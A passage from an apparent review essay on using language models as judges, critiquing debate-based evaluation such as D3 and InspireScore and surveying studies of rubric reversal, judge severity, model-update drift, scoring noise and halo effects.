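It isn't clear whether the single-judge baseline used the rubric. The main text says that the judge directly selected the better answer, but the prompt in the appendix tells it to score both answers on the same six criteria and add up the scores. If the appendix is right, the baseline already used the rubric, so the rubric can't explain D3's advantage. The judge would also have had to assess how well each answer addressed its opponent's points, even though neither answer was written as a reply to the other. If the main text is right, the rubric, the debate and the jury all distinguish D3 from the baseline, so the comparison can't isolate the rubric's effect.

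An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, might have settled this, but D3's varies only the number of jurors and whether they have personas.

| Jury | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Same verdict after swapping the answers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% | 0.45 |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% | 0.47 |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% | 0.54 |
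| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% | 0.58 |

The juror without a persona has the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge. This juror may have read the debate and the judge's scores, in which case neither helped. Or the row may just repeat the single-judge baseline, with no debate, in which case the step to five jurors may also include the effect of adding a debate. Either way, no row isolates the effect of the rubric. The larger jury accounts for 8.8 points of the improvement and the personas for the other 3.8, so none of it is left to attribute to the rubric.

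Voting can raise accuracy without any debate. If five jurors each choose correctly 72.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority is correct with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.725^{\,j}\, 0.275^{\,5-j} \approx 0.868$$

This 86.8% is higher than either protocol's accuracy. Real jurors would gain less from voting, since five copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, also warn that a majority vote can be wrong even when individual agents have the right answer. In their method, the judges reason together and refine their responses. Still, the calculation shows why D3 needs a comparison with five judges who vote without reading a debate.

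The choice of personas hardly mattered. In ten trials with five personas drawn at random from a pool of 50, average accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the hand-picked set and 82.7% for jurors without personas. The personas probably don't help by adding expertise, because all the jurors are the same model. They may help by making the jurors' mistakes less alike, which would make voting more useful.

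The first version of the paper reported very different results. GPT-4-Turbo as a single judge agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 85% of the time, about as often as MORE does in the revised version. MORE scored 88%, SAMRE 90%, and SAMRE without a jury 92%. All six models in that experiment did better without the jury, but the revised version attributes most of the improvement to the jury.

Different ways of handling ties might explain the change in the baseline, since GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench was much higher when Zheng and colleagues left ties out. The reversal in the jury's effect is harder to explain.

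The first version contains a better test of debate. Its single judge scored the answers with a rubric, and with no jury, the judge's scores presumably decided the SAMRE debates too. The rise from 85% to 92% would then come from scoring debated defences instead of bare answers. It still wouldn't show that this rubric is better than another one, or than none.

Some figures in the revised version are inconsistent. MORE with personas scored 80.6% on objective tasks such as coding and mathematics and 80.9% on subjective ones such as writing and role play, so its average can't be the reported 85.1%. SAMRE's accuracy is 92% in the analysis of early stopping but 86.3% in the main results.

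The kappas are also puzzling. The single judge's kappa of 0.45 follows from 72.5% agreement if chance agreement is 50%. On that assumption, MORE's kappa should be 0.70, but the reported 0.58 requires chance agreement of about 65% on the same benchmark. D3 may well be better than a single judge, but these problems make the size of the improvement hard to trust.

### Do more advocates and more rounds help in theory?

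Harrasse and colleagues also give mathematical arguments for their design. One theorem says that having several advocates widens the gap between the two answers' scores. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the judge's scores for a single defence of answer 1 and of answer 2. If there are $k$ independent defences of each answer and only the best one counts, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two best scores. The theorem states that

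$$\mathbb{E}\,|m_1 - m_2| > \mathbb{E}\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions.

By a related theorem, the same result holds if the better answer's scores "stochastically dominate" the worse answer's. This means that a defence of the better answer is at least as likely to reach any given score as a defence of the worse one.

A small example shows that both statements are false. Suppose defences of the better answer always score 15, while those of the worse answer score 5 or 15 with equal probability. The better answer meets the condition. With one defence each, the gap is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the expected gap is 5. With three defences each, the better answer's best score is still 15. The worse answer's best score is also 15 unless all three of its defences score 5, which happens one time in eight, so the expected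 gap falls to 10/8 = 1.25.

The proof relies on a faulty premise that the better answer gains more from extra attempts. This is an explicit assumption in the first version, and in the revised version it is supposed to follow from the better answer's higher scores. But an answer whose defences always score 15 gains nothing from extra attempts, while a weak answer with erratic defences needs only one lucky attempt to gain.

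In other cases the gap widens. If the worse answer always scores 5 and the better one is equally likely to score 5 or 15, taking the best of three defences raises the expected gap from 5 to 8.75. So taking the best defence helps whichever answer's defences vary more in score.

A wider gap isn't necessarily better either, because the theorem doesn't account for which answer is ahead. Suppose the better answer always scores 12 and the worse one is equally likely to score 5 or 15, for an average of 10. With one defence each, the better answer wins half the time, but with three each and only the best one counted, it wins one time in eight. The better answer doesn't stochastically dominate here, since only the worse one can reach 15. MORE, as described, also merges the defences instead of choosing the best one, and the merged text could score higher or lower than the best of the three.

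Another theorem is about SAMRE, and is meant to show that the scores settle on the true difference between the answers as the debate goes on. It treats the gap after round $r$, written $\delta_r$ and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers in that range. If the gap has grown in $w_r$ of the $r$ rounds so far, its expected value is

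$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_r] = \frac{\alpha_0 + w_r}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + r}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent the starting assumptions. The theorem says that if this expected value approaches the true difference $\Delta$, then the gap itself will almost certainly end up close to $\Delta$.

The theorem's condition assumes nearly everything that needs proving. A biased judge's scores could settle on the wrong value, and the theorem assumes that they don't. It proves only that the random variation shrinks over time, which is a property of this Beta distribution. The abstract nevertheless states that the probability of ranking the answers wrongly goes to zero.

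The model also wrongly uses how often the gap grows as a measure of how large it is. If the two sides start level and the gap grows by 2 points in each of five rounds, it ends at 10 points out of a possible 114, or about 0.09. But with $\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$, the formula gives (1 + 5)/(2 + 5), or about 0.86.

Harrasse and colleagues add a bound implying that, after enough rounds, the gap will almost certainly be close to 1. This agrees with the theorem only if the true difference is as large as the scale allows, with one side getting 120 points and the other 6. The proof in the first version reaches this bound by assuming that the gap eventually grows in almost every round. A judge that follows the instruction to make the scores diverge might produce that pattern whichever answer is right.

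### Other rubrics for debates

D3 has one model judge accuracy and reasoning along with everything else. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses separate procedures for facts and logic. Its rubric, InspireScore, has six criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. A language model scores four of them (emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance) in each round, and the program averages each criterion's scores over the rounds.

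The scores for the other two criteria are fractions. For "fact authenticity", a model splits each speech into factual claims and checks them with a web search, and the score is the share of claims it finds true. For "logical validity", a model translates the argument into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every whale is a mammal". It then applies rules of inference, and the score is the share of the speaker's conclusions that follow.

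This rubric can tell apart the two bad whale arguments from earlier. Argument A should score well on facts and badly on logic, because its statements are true but its reasoning is bad. Argument B should do the opposite, because it is valid but has a false premise. These scores depend on an accurate translation. If the model adds a missing premise while translating and doesn't flag it, it can turn a bad argument into a valid one. Many reasonable everyday arguments also fail a strict test of validity.

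The published totals match a plain average of the six scores, so facts and logic together make up a third of the result. In D3, accuracy and strength of reasoning also make up a third. Both totals are sums, so high scores for presentation can offset a low score for a serious error.

Wang and colleagues compared InspireScore with the ratings of three people with master's degrees and debating experience, who rated both sides of 100 debates that a small Llama model had with itself. The total InspireScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.643 with the average human rating, compared with 0.394 for Debatrix, an earlier system for judging debates. Among the individual criteria, the correlation was highest for emotional appeal (0.445) and clarity (0.442), and lowest for logical validity (0.341) and fact authenticity (0.230).

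The study doesn't show that the fact check is the worst part of the system, because it has no independent record of which claims were true. The human raters may have missed false claims that a web search caught, or the search may have misled the model. Wang and colleagues argue that the six criteria measure distinct things because none of them correlates above 0.5 with human judgment. That doesn't follow, since two criteria could each correlate weakly with human ratings and still be almost identical to each other.

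InspireScore also predicted the winners of 100 human debates from the website DebateArt with a smaller error than Debatrix or GPT-4, though the winner of a debate isn't necessarily right.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, gave more weight to how the sides responded to each other. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, and each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The rubric's five criteria were "clash", which required debaters to quote the exact claim they were attacking; the quality of the evidence; logical validity; whether a debater left any argument unanswered; and how well each side compared the importance of the two cases.

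The debaters knew these rules but couldn't tell how well they were doing. After each speech they privately stated their chance of winning. The average started at 73% and rose to 83%, although it should have been 50% because the two sides' chances add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. Even when models debated a copy of themselves and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57% on average. An advocate's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it is winning, even after further rounds.

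*The Confident Liar* (2026) describes a debate between two models, a "Constructor" and an "Auditor". An AI judge scores both on how well they follow instructions, justify their claims and ground them in evidence, and can separately flag a critical failure. The Constructor's confidence predicted these failures much better than the Auditor's did, scoring 0.804 versus 0.634 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

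The four rubrics divide their attention differently:

| Rubric | Facts and reasoning | Presentation and relevance | Response to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Accuracy and sources; strength of reasoning | Relevance; depth; clarity | Addressing the opponent's points |
| InspireScore | Fact authenticity; logical validity | Emotional appeal; clarity; arrangement; relevance | None |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Evidence; logical validity | None | Clash; unanswered arguments; comparison of the cases |
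| *The Confident Liar* | Justification; grounding in evidence; critical-failure flag | Following instructions | None |

### When the right answer is known

The experiments with D3 and InspireScore use human opinion as the standard, so they can't show whether a debate leads a judge to the truth. To test that, researchers need questions with a known answer that the judge can't look up.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two people who had read the story each defended a different answer, and a third who hadn't read it was the judge. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants had debated competitively.

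The judges didn't use a rubric to reach their verdicts. After each round they stated the probability that each answer was correct, and then stopped or asked for another round. Their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once gets −1, and one who ends at 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds gets about −0.25. Being confidently wrong is very costly, so judges do best by reporting what they really believe.

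In 154 debates, the judges favoured the correct answer 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single person who defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, and consultants defending the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

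When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. It is also a very old model, so the result may not apply to current ones.

The human debaters had an important advantage over D3's advocates because they had read a story that the judge hadn't. They could quote from it, so an opponent could give the judge evidence that the first debater had left out. D3's advocates have the same question and answers as the judge, and any facts they add come from the memory of the same model. They may still point out something the judge overlooked, but the 84% isn't evidence that D3 would work equally well.

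After each debate, the participants also filled in a rubric-like form. They rated each debater from 1 to 5 on clarity, from "completely muddled" to "completely clear", and on clash, from no engagement to addressing all of the other side's arguments. Judges also rated how convincing each debater's evidence was. If the debaters with the correct answer got higher ratings, that would be some evidence that such criteria help identify the correct answer.

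Michael and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they do compare human debaters with GPT-4. Judges rated clash at 2.5 on average for humans and 1.6 for GPT-4, and evidence at 2.5 and 2.2. Judges were also right more often about the human debates, but the difference was not significant. Humans also quoted almost three times as much text per round as GPT-4, so even a real difference in accuracy might not have been caused by clash.

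Michael and colleagues recorded the problems in each debate where the judge chose the wrong answer, and their percentages fit a total of 24 such debates. In 11 of these, the debater with the correct answer failed to use important evidence. In five, that debater didn't respond to the other side, and in only one was the debate hard to follow. A criterion like D3's "effectiveness in addressing the opponent's points" would have lowered the correct side's score in those five debates.

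This doesn't show that clash is usually misleading. Michael and colleagues looked for these faults only in the debates with wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often the debater with the wrong answer failed to respond in the others. Comparing the ratings from all the debates would also have a problem, because participants filled in the form after learning the correct answer. A judge who has just learned that a debater defended a falsehood may remember that debater as less clear (a halo effect). Testing whether clarity and clash indicate which answer is correct would require judges to rate them before seeing the answer.

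## What do the judge's numbers measure?

A judge's score should depend only on the answer and the rubric's criteria. But the same answer can get a different score if the levels are renumbered, a different model judges it, or the same prompt is run again. Researchers can measure these effects by scoring the same answers repeatedly and changing at most one thing each time.

### Turning the scale upside down

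A rubric means the same thing whether 5 stands for "excellent" and 1 for "very poor" or the other way round. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges treat the two versions alike. Seven judges scored the answers in five benchmarks with the normal numbering and again with it reversed, using the same criteria. Kim and colleagues then converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 on a 1-to-5 scale and from 11 on a 1-to-10 scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same score both times.

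Some scores change even when the prompt doesn't. The study set the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, to 0, but on the ten-point benchmark two of the judges still repeated only 64% of their scores exactly. To subtract this noise, Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric a second time and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

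where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stayed the same when the judge repeated the normal rubric, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that stayed the same after reversal and conversion.

The study tested seven judges on each of five benchmarks. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 pairs and made no difference in the other. In 30 pairs the drop was more than 2 percentage points, the margin the study allowed for noise, and in 25 of those its confidence interval was entirely above zero. The drop ranged from 0 to 25 points on the four benchmarks with five levels, and from 7 to 33 points on MT-Bench, which has ten. The two ranges aren't comparable, because a longer scale gives a judge's scores more ways to differ from each other.

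The results on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, show why the subtraction matters:

| Judge | Same score on repeat | Same score after reversal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust if we only compare their scores under normal and reversed numbering. But GPT-5.4 would have changed many of those scores even if the numbering had stayed the same, while Gemma almost never changes a score unless the numbering changes.

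A further check on GPT-4o-mini suggests that it applied a different standard on the reversed scale, and did so fairly consistently, rather than scoring erratically. On a subset of the summaries, it repeated its own reversed scores 87% of the time, nearly as often as its normal ones, but the two sets of scores matched only 65% of the time.

The measure counts a move from 3 to 4 the same as a move from 1 to 5, so it shows how often scores change but not by how much. On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each question, reversing the scale changed scores enough to alter which system came first for two of the seven judges.

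On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the source article, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check the answer against something else. This is only a hypothesis, and it has exceptions. GPT-5.4 was most affected on consistency, and safety was among the most affected categories on BiGGen-Bench despite its fairly explicit criteria.

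The paper also proposes scoring every answer in both directions and averaging the two scores. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single normal score. But averaging any two scores reduces noise, so the fair comparison is with the average of two scores in the same direction. In 20 such comparisons, the mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores.

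Ordinary design choices can also change a judge's results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and decide whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. On the accuracy task, a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points, though the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. Leniency can change without affecting accuracy because both kinds of error lower accuracy equally, so a judge that only errs by passing ten wrong answers is as accurate as one that only errs by failing ten right answers.

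### The middle of the scale

Some parts of a scale are also more reliable than others. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an AI judge, GLM 5.2, score about 257,000 chatbot responses from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored 2,765 of the responses without seeing the first scores.

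Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the two judges agree on 81% of responses when scores are grouped into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). That figure mostly reflects the high scores, which make up about two-thirds of the total. Opus gave high scores to 91% of the responses that the other judge scored high, but middle scores to only 46% of those that the other judge scored in the middle. It scored 37% of that middle group high and 17% low.

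A middle score often means a response is partly right. One response gave the correct dates of China's college entrance exam for 2023 and 2024, but added a general rule that contradicted them. GLM gave it a 5. Another judge might reasonably treat the rule as a minor slip or a serious error, and the instruction to score accuracy doesn't specify which. The grouping exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a middle score can move up or down into another group, while a high score can only move down. Even so, if a benchmark treats everything above 6 as acceptable, changing the judge would often change the result for these responses.

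### Harsh and lenient judges

Judges can also disagree about the whole scale, just as some teachers mark more harshly than others. Researchers in educational measurement have developed ways to detect such differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied these methods to 12 AI judges and 2,377 student essays, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection.

Brazilian students practising for ENEM, the national secondary-school exam, wrote 977 of the essays in Portuguese. The ENEM rubric has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays were in English and came from ASAP, a public collection that includes scores from two trained graders. Each judge scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only the Portuguese ones.

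The table shows seven of the judges. The first and last columns give the average difference from the human scores, so a negative number means the judge was harsher.

| Judge | ENEM, points out of 1,000 | ENEM, correlation with human scores | ASAP, % of the score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
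| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On ENEM, the most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart on average, or 44 points per criterion, which is more than a full level. But all 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by its correlation would have seen little difference between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6.

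The human scores that set the zero point here aren't an ideal standard. They came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who graded it. If those graders were generous, the judges were less harsh than they seem, but the 219-point gap between the judges would remain because it doesn't depend on the zero point.

ASAP gives a better idea of how much trained people differ. In each of its four sets of essays, the two graders' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the graders'.

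A model's severity isn't fixed either. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on ENEM, but it was slightly harsher than Sonnet 4.6 on ASAP. The language, the rubric and the students all differed, so we can't tell which caused the change. The rubric's wording alone can have an effect. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) but changed much more for the English ones (0.56). Asking for one overall mark on the Portuguese essays, instead of five separate ones, changed some judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

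Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. If the pass mark on ENEM is 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed by the human scores but failed by Nova Lite's. Correcting for Nova Lite's average severity, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed by Nova Lite's corrected scores and failed by the human scores.

A single correction of this kind assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern would appear with any new grader, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human grader underrated, and a new grader will tend to score those higher.

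To remove that effect, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by one human grader's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other grader's. On two of the four sets, the judges still scored the essays closer together than that grader did, which favours weak writers over strong ones. On one set they didn't, and on another they spread the scores further apart.

### When the developer updates the judge

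Most people use AI judges through a company's servers, and the company replaces its models every few months. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays, and in every pair the two models' average scores differed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
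| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

The correlation stayed level or rose slightly with each update, so it doesn't reveal how much the scores shifted. If a school used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, and its students wrote equally well in both years, the average score would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. The company doesn't predict the direction of a shift, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

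Quadratic weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same when severity shifted. Users can't tell from a drop in kappa which way the scores moved or how far, but they can find out by re-scoring a fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect every shift except the smallest.

The study can't separate a change in the model from a change in the software that runs it, but either would cause the user the same trouble. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable to Sunkavalli during the study, so it has no scores on the English essays. A researcher who had relied on Sonnet 4 as a judge could no longer use it to score new answers.

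### Asking the same judge again

One could ask the judge for several scores and average them. How much this helps depends on how much of the variation comes from chance. Sunkavalli divided the variation in the ENEM totals into its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges are harsher than others | 16.7% |
| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
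| Judges disagree about particular topics | 1.0% |
| The same judge gives a different score when asked again | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the last row of the table. Suppose the right score is the average over a large number of judges like these. Based on the variances behind the table, the error in a single score from a randomly chosen judge would have a standard deviation of about 98 points. Averaging an unlimited number of scores from that judge would reduce it only to about 88. These figures are optimistic because they leave out any error that all the judges share.

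Repetition looks much better on a statistic called dependability, which shows how reproducible the average of $k$ scores is:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeated scores. With the average judge's noise, one score gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. Nine of the judges reached 0.80 with one score, and the other three reached it with two. But the formula doesn't include severity, so a judge that took 200 points off every essay would be just as dependable.

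On three of the four ASAP sets, even the best judge's average of three scores was further from the human scores than the two trained graders' scores were from each other. On the fourth, the best judge did slightly better than the graders.

Much of the noise was also avoidable. The judges ran at temperature 0.7, and between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores disappeared at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used temperature 1.0 and found that a judge's verdict on a question flipped 13.6% of the time on average. A flip shows only that the judge is inconsistent, since the first verdict may have been the wrong one, though the paper describes the rate as 13.6 incorrect outcomes on a benchmark of 100 questions. The flips were concentrated in certain questions, and 28% of the questions would need at least 15 trials for a result that is 90% faithful.

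Noise in the judges' scores can easily hide small differences between systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated noise floors, below which a difference in scores is too small to trust, of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement reported in the papers it collected was 0.28 points, below all of these floors. Adding judges helps less if they come from the same model family, since judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. The paper attributes these noise floors to scoring each answer separately with a rubric, not to language models, which were more self-consistent than human experts on a matched test.

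### Are five scores really five measurements?

Averaging a rubric's scores across several criteria can also reduce noise, since errors on separate criteria might cancel out. It helps less when there is a halo effect, because averaging can't remove an error that all the scores share.

Correlations between the scores themselves can't measure halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model of what each score should be:

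$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that the judge chooses level $k$. It depends on the quality of the essay ($\theta$), the severity of the judge ($\alpha$), the difficulty of the criterion ($\delta$), a small adjustment for each repeated run ($\rho$) and the difficulty of reaching that level ($\tau_k$). The residual is the actual score minus the model's prediction. If a judge's residuals are positive on all five criteria for one essay and negative on all five for another, something is affecting the five scores together.

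The average correlation between residuals on different criteria was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. This has a measurable cost. If $n$ scores have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent errors, the second factor would be 1. With five criteria and a correlation of 0.264, it is 2.056, so the five scores are as precise as 5 / 2.056, or about 2.4, independent ones. Adding criteria helps less and less. Ten criteria with the same correlation would be as precise as about 3.0 independent scores, and no number of criteria could be as precise as more than 1 / 0.264, or about 3.8. The calculation treats the residuals as errors, but a judge with a different, defensible view of an essay's overall quality would also have correlated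 residuals.

Human graders had more of this problem than the AI judges when Sunkavalli had both score the same essays, from two ASAP sets, on the same traits. On one set, the two humans had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47, and the median judge had 0.19. On the other, the humans had 0.53 and 0.59, and the median judge had 0.37. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested the opposite, with an average residual correlation of 0.148 for the trained ASAP graders and 0.264 for the judges, but the judges had scored different essays in a different language with a different rubric.

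The residual correlations for the first set's graders were between 0.00 and 0.07 in the first comparison and rose to 0.36 and 0.47 in the second because the calculation changed, not because the human scores had become more correlated. The first calculation estimated the quality of the essays from the human scores alone. The second also used scores from 11 judges, which probably had most of the influence on the estimates. A human who simply disagreed with the judges about an essay would then have similar residuals on every trait, and this would look like halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans, just as the first may have been unfair to the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

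Requesting each score separately gives better evidence that a judge's scores influence one another. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in its own request, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. By the formula above, five scores are then worth about 3.0 independent ones, up from about 2.2.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already concluded that language models confuse the criteria used to judge generated text. They sorted these criteria into 11 aspects and made edits that each targeted a particular aspect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives fluency and relevance as an example of criteria that get confused, and describes the problem as a lack of discriminant validity. This kind of validity requires measures of different things to give different results.

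*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) reports an extreme case of correlation between criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. Four judges compared each response with a standard response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. One would expect completeness and conciseness, at least, to conflict fairly often, since covering more points usually takes more words.

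This 0.93 isn't comparable with Sunkavalli's 0.264, because it describes the scores, not the residuals. The equivalent figures for the ENEM essays were 0.64 for the human scores and 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges. Scoring the criteria separately changed the numbers on Arena-Hard Auto considerably but preserved the ranking of the models. The way the judges produced the scores therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

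Each judge also gave an overall verdict, and Feuer and colleagues tested how well the five criterion scores predicted it. They fitted a weighted sum of the scores and a more flexible formula with squares and products. The better of the two left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. It left 71% unexplained for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and up to 90.5% when that model didn't reason first.

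Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges don't follow the rubric. But they prompted the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, while their formulas used the same weights for every question. A judge that gave correctness more weight for mathematics and style more weight for poetry would have been following instructions, yet the formulas would have explained its verdicts badly. Varying weights probably can't account for the 90.5%, though they might account for the 26%. All four judges are also old models now.

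### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Since expert verdicts are expensive, it is tempting to check a judge by looking only at its own scores. Internal consistency measures whether the items of a test tend to agree, so that an answer that meets one criterion usually meets the others too. For yes-or-no criteria, the usual measure is a coefficient called KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

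$K$ is the number of criteria, $p_i$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is close to 1 when the criteria tend to be met or missed together, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that we can learn little about the judge from this. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims to include, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

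Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of the individual claims, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523, so by this measure a perfect judge would have looked about as mediocre in reliability as Haiku.

KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality. If every answer contains about half the claims, meeting one criterion doesn't predict meeting another, and KR-20 is low. It is higher when some answers contain nearly all the claims and others almost none, because an answer that meets one criterion then usually meets the rest. In Zhu's simulations, changing only how much the answers differed raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

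Halo can raise KR-20. If Haiku had made its errors at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but its errors clustered within the same answers and questions, which raised the figure to 0.522. In the extreme case, a judge that looked only at the length of an answer and gave all ten criteria the same verdict would have a KR-20 of exactly 1.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a judge's verdict they could predict without seeing the answer. They used HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians for individual medical conversations. Four models answered the questions, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

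The classifier was right 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the answers. Always guessing the more common verdict was right 78% to 89% of the time on the main set of questions, so balanced accuracy is more informative. It averages the accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, which means that always giving the same verdict scores 50%. The classifier scored 80% to 88%.

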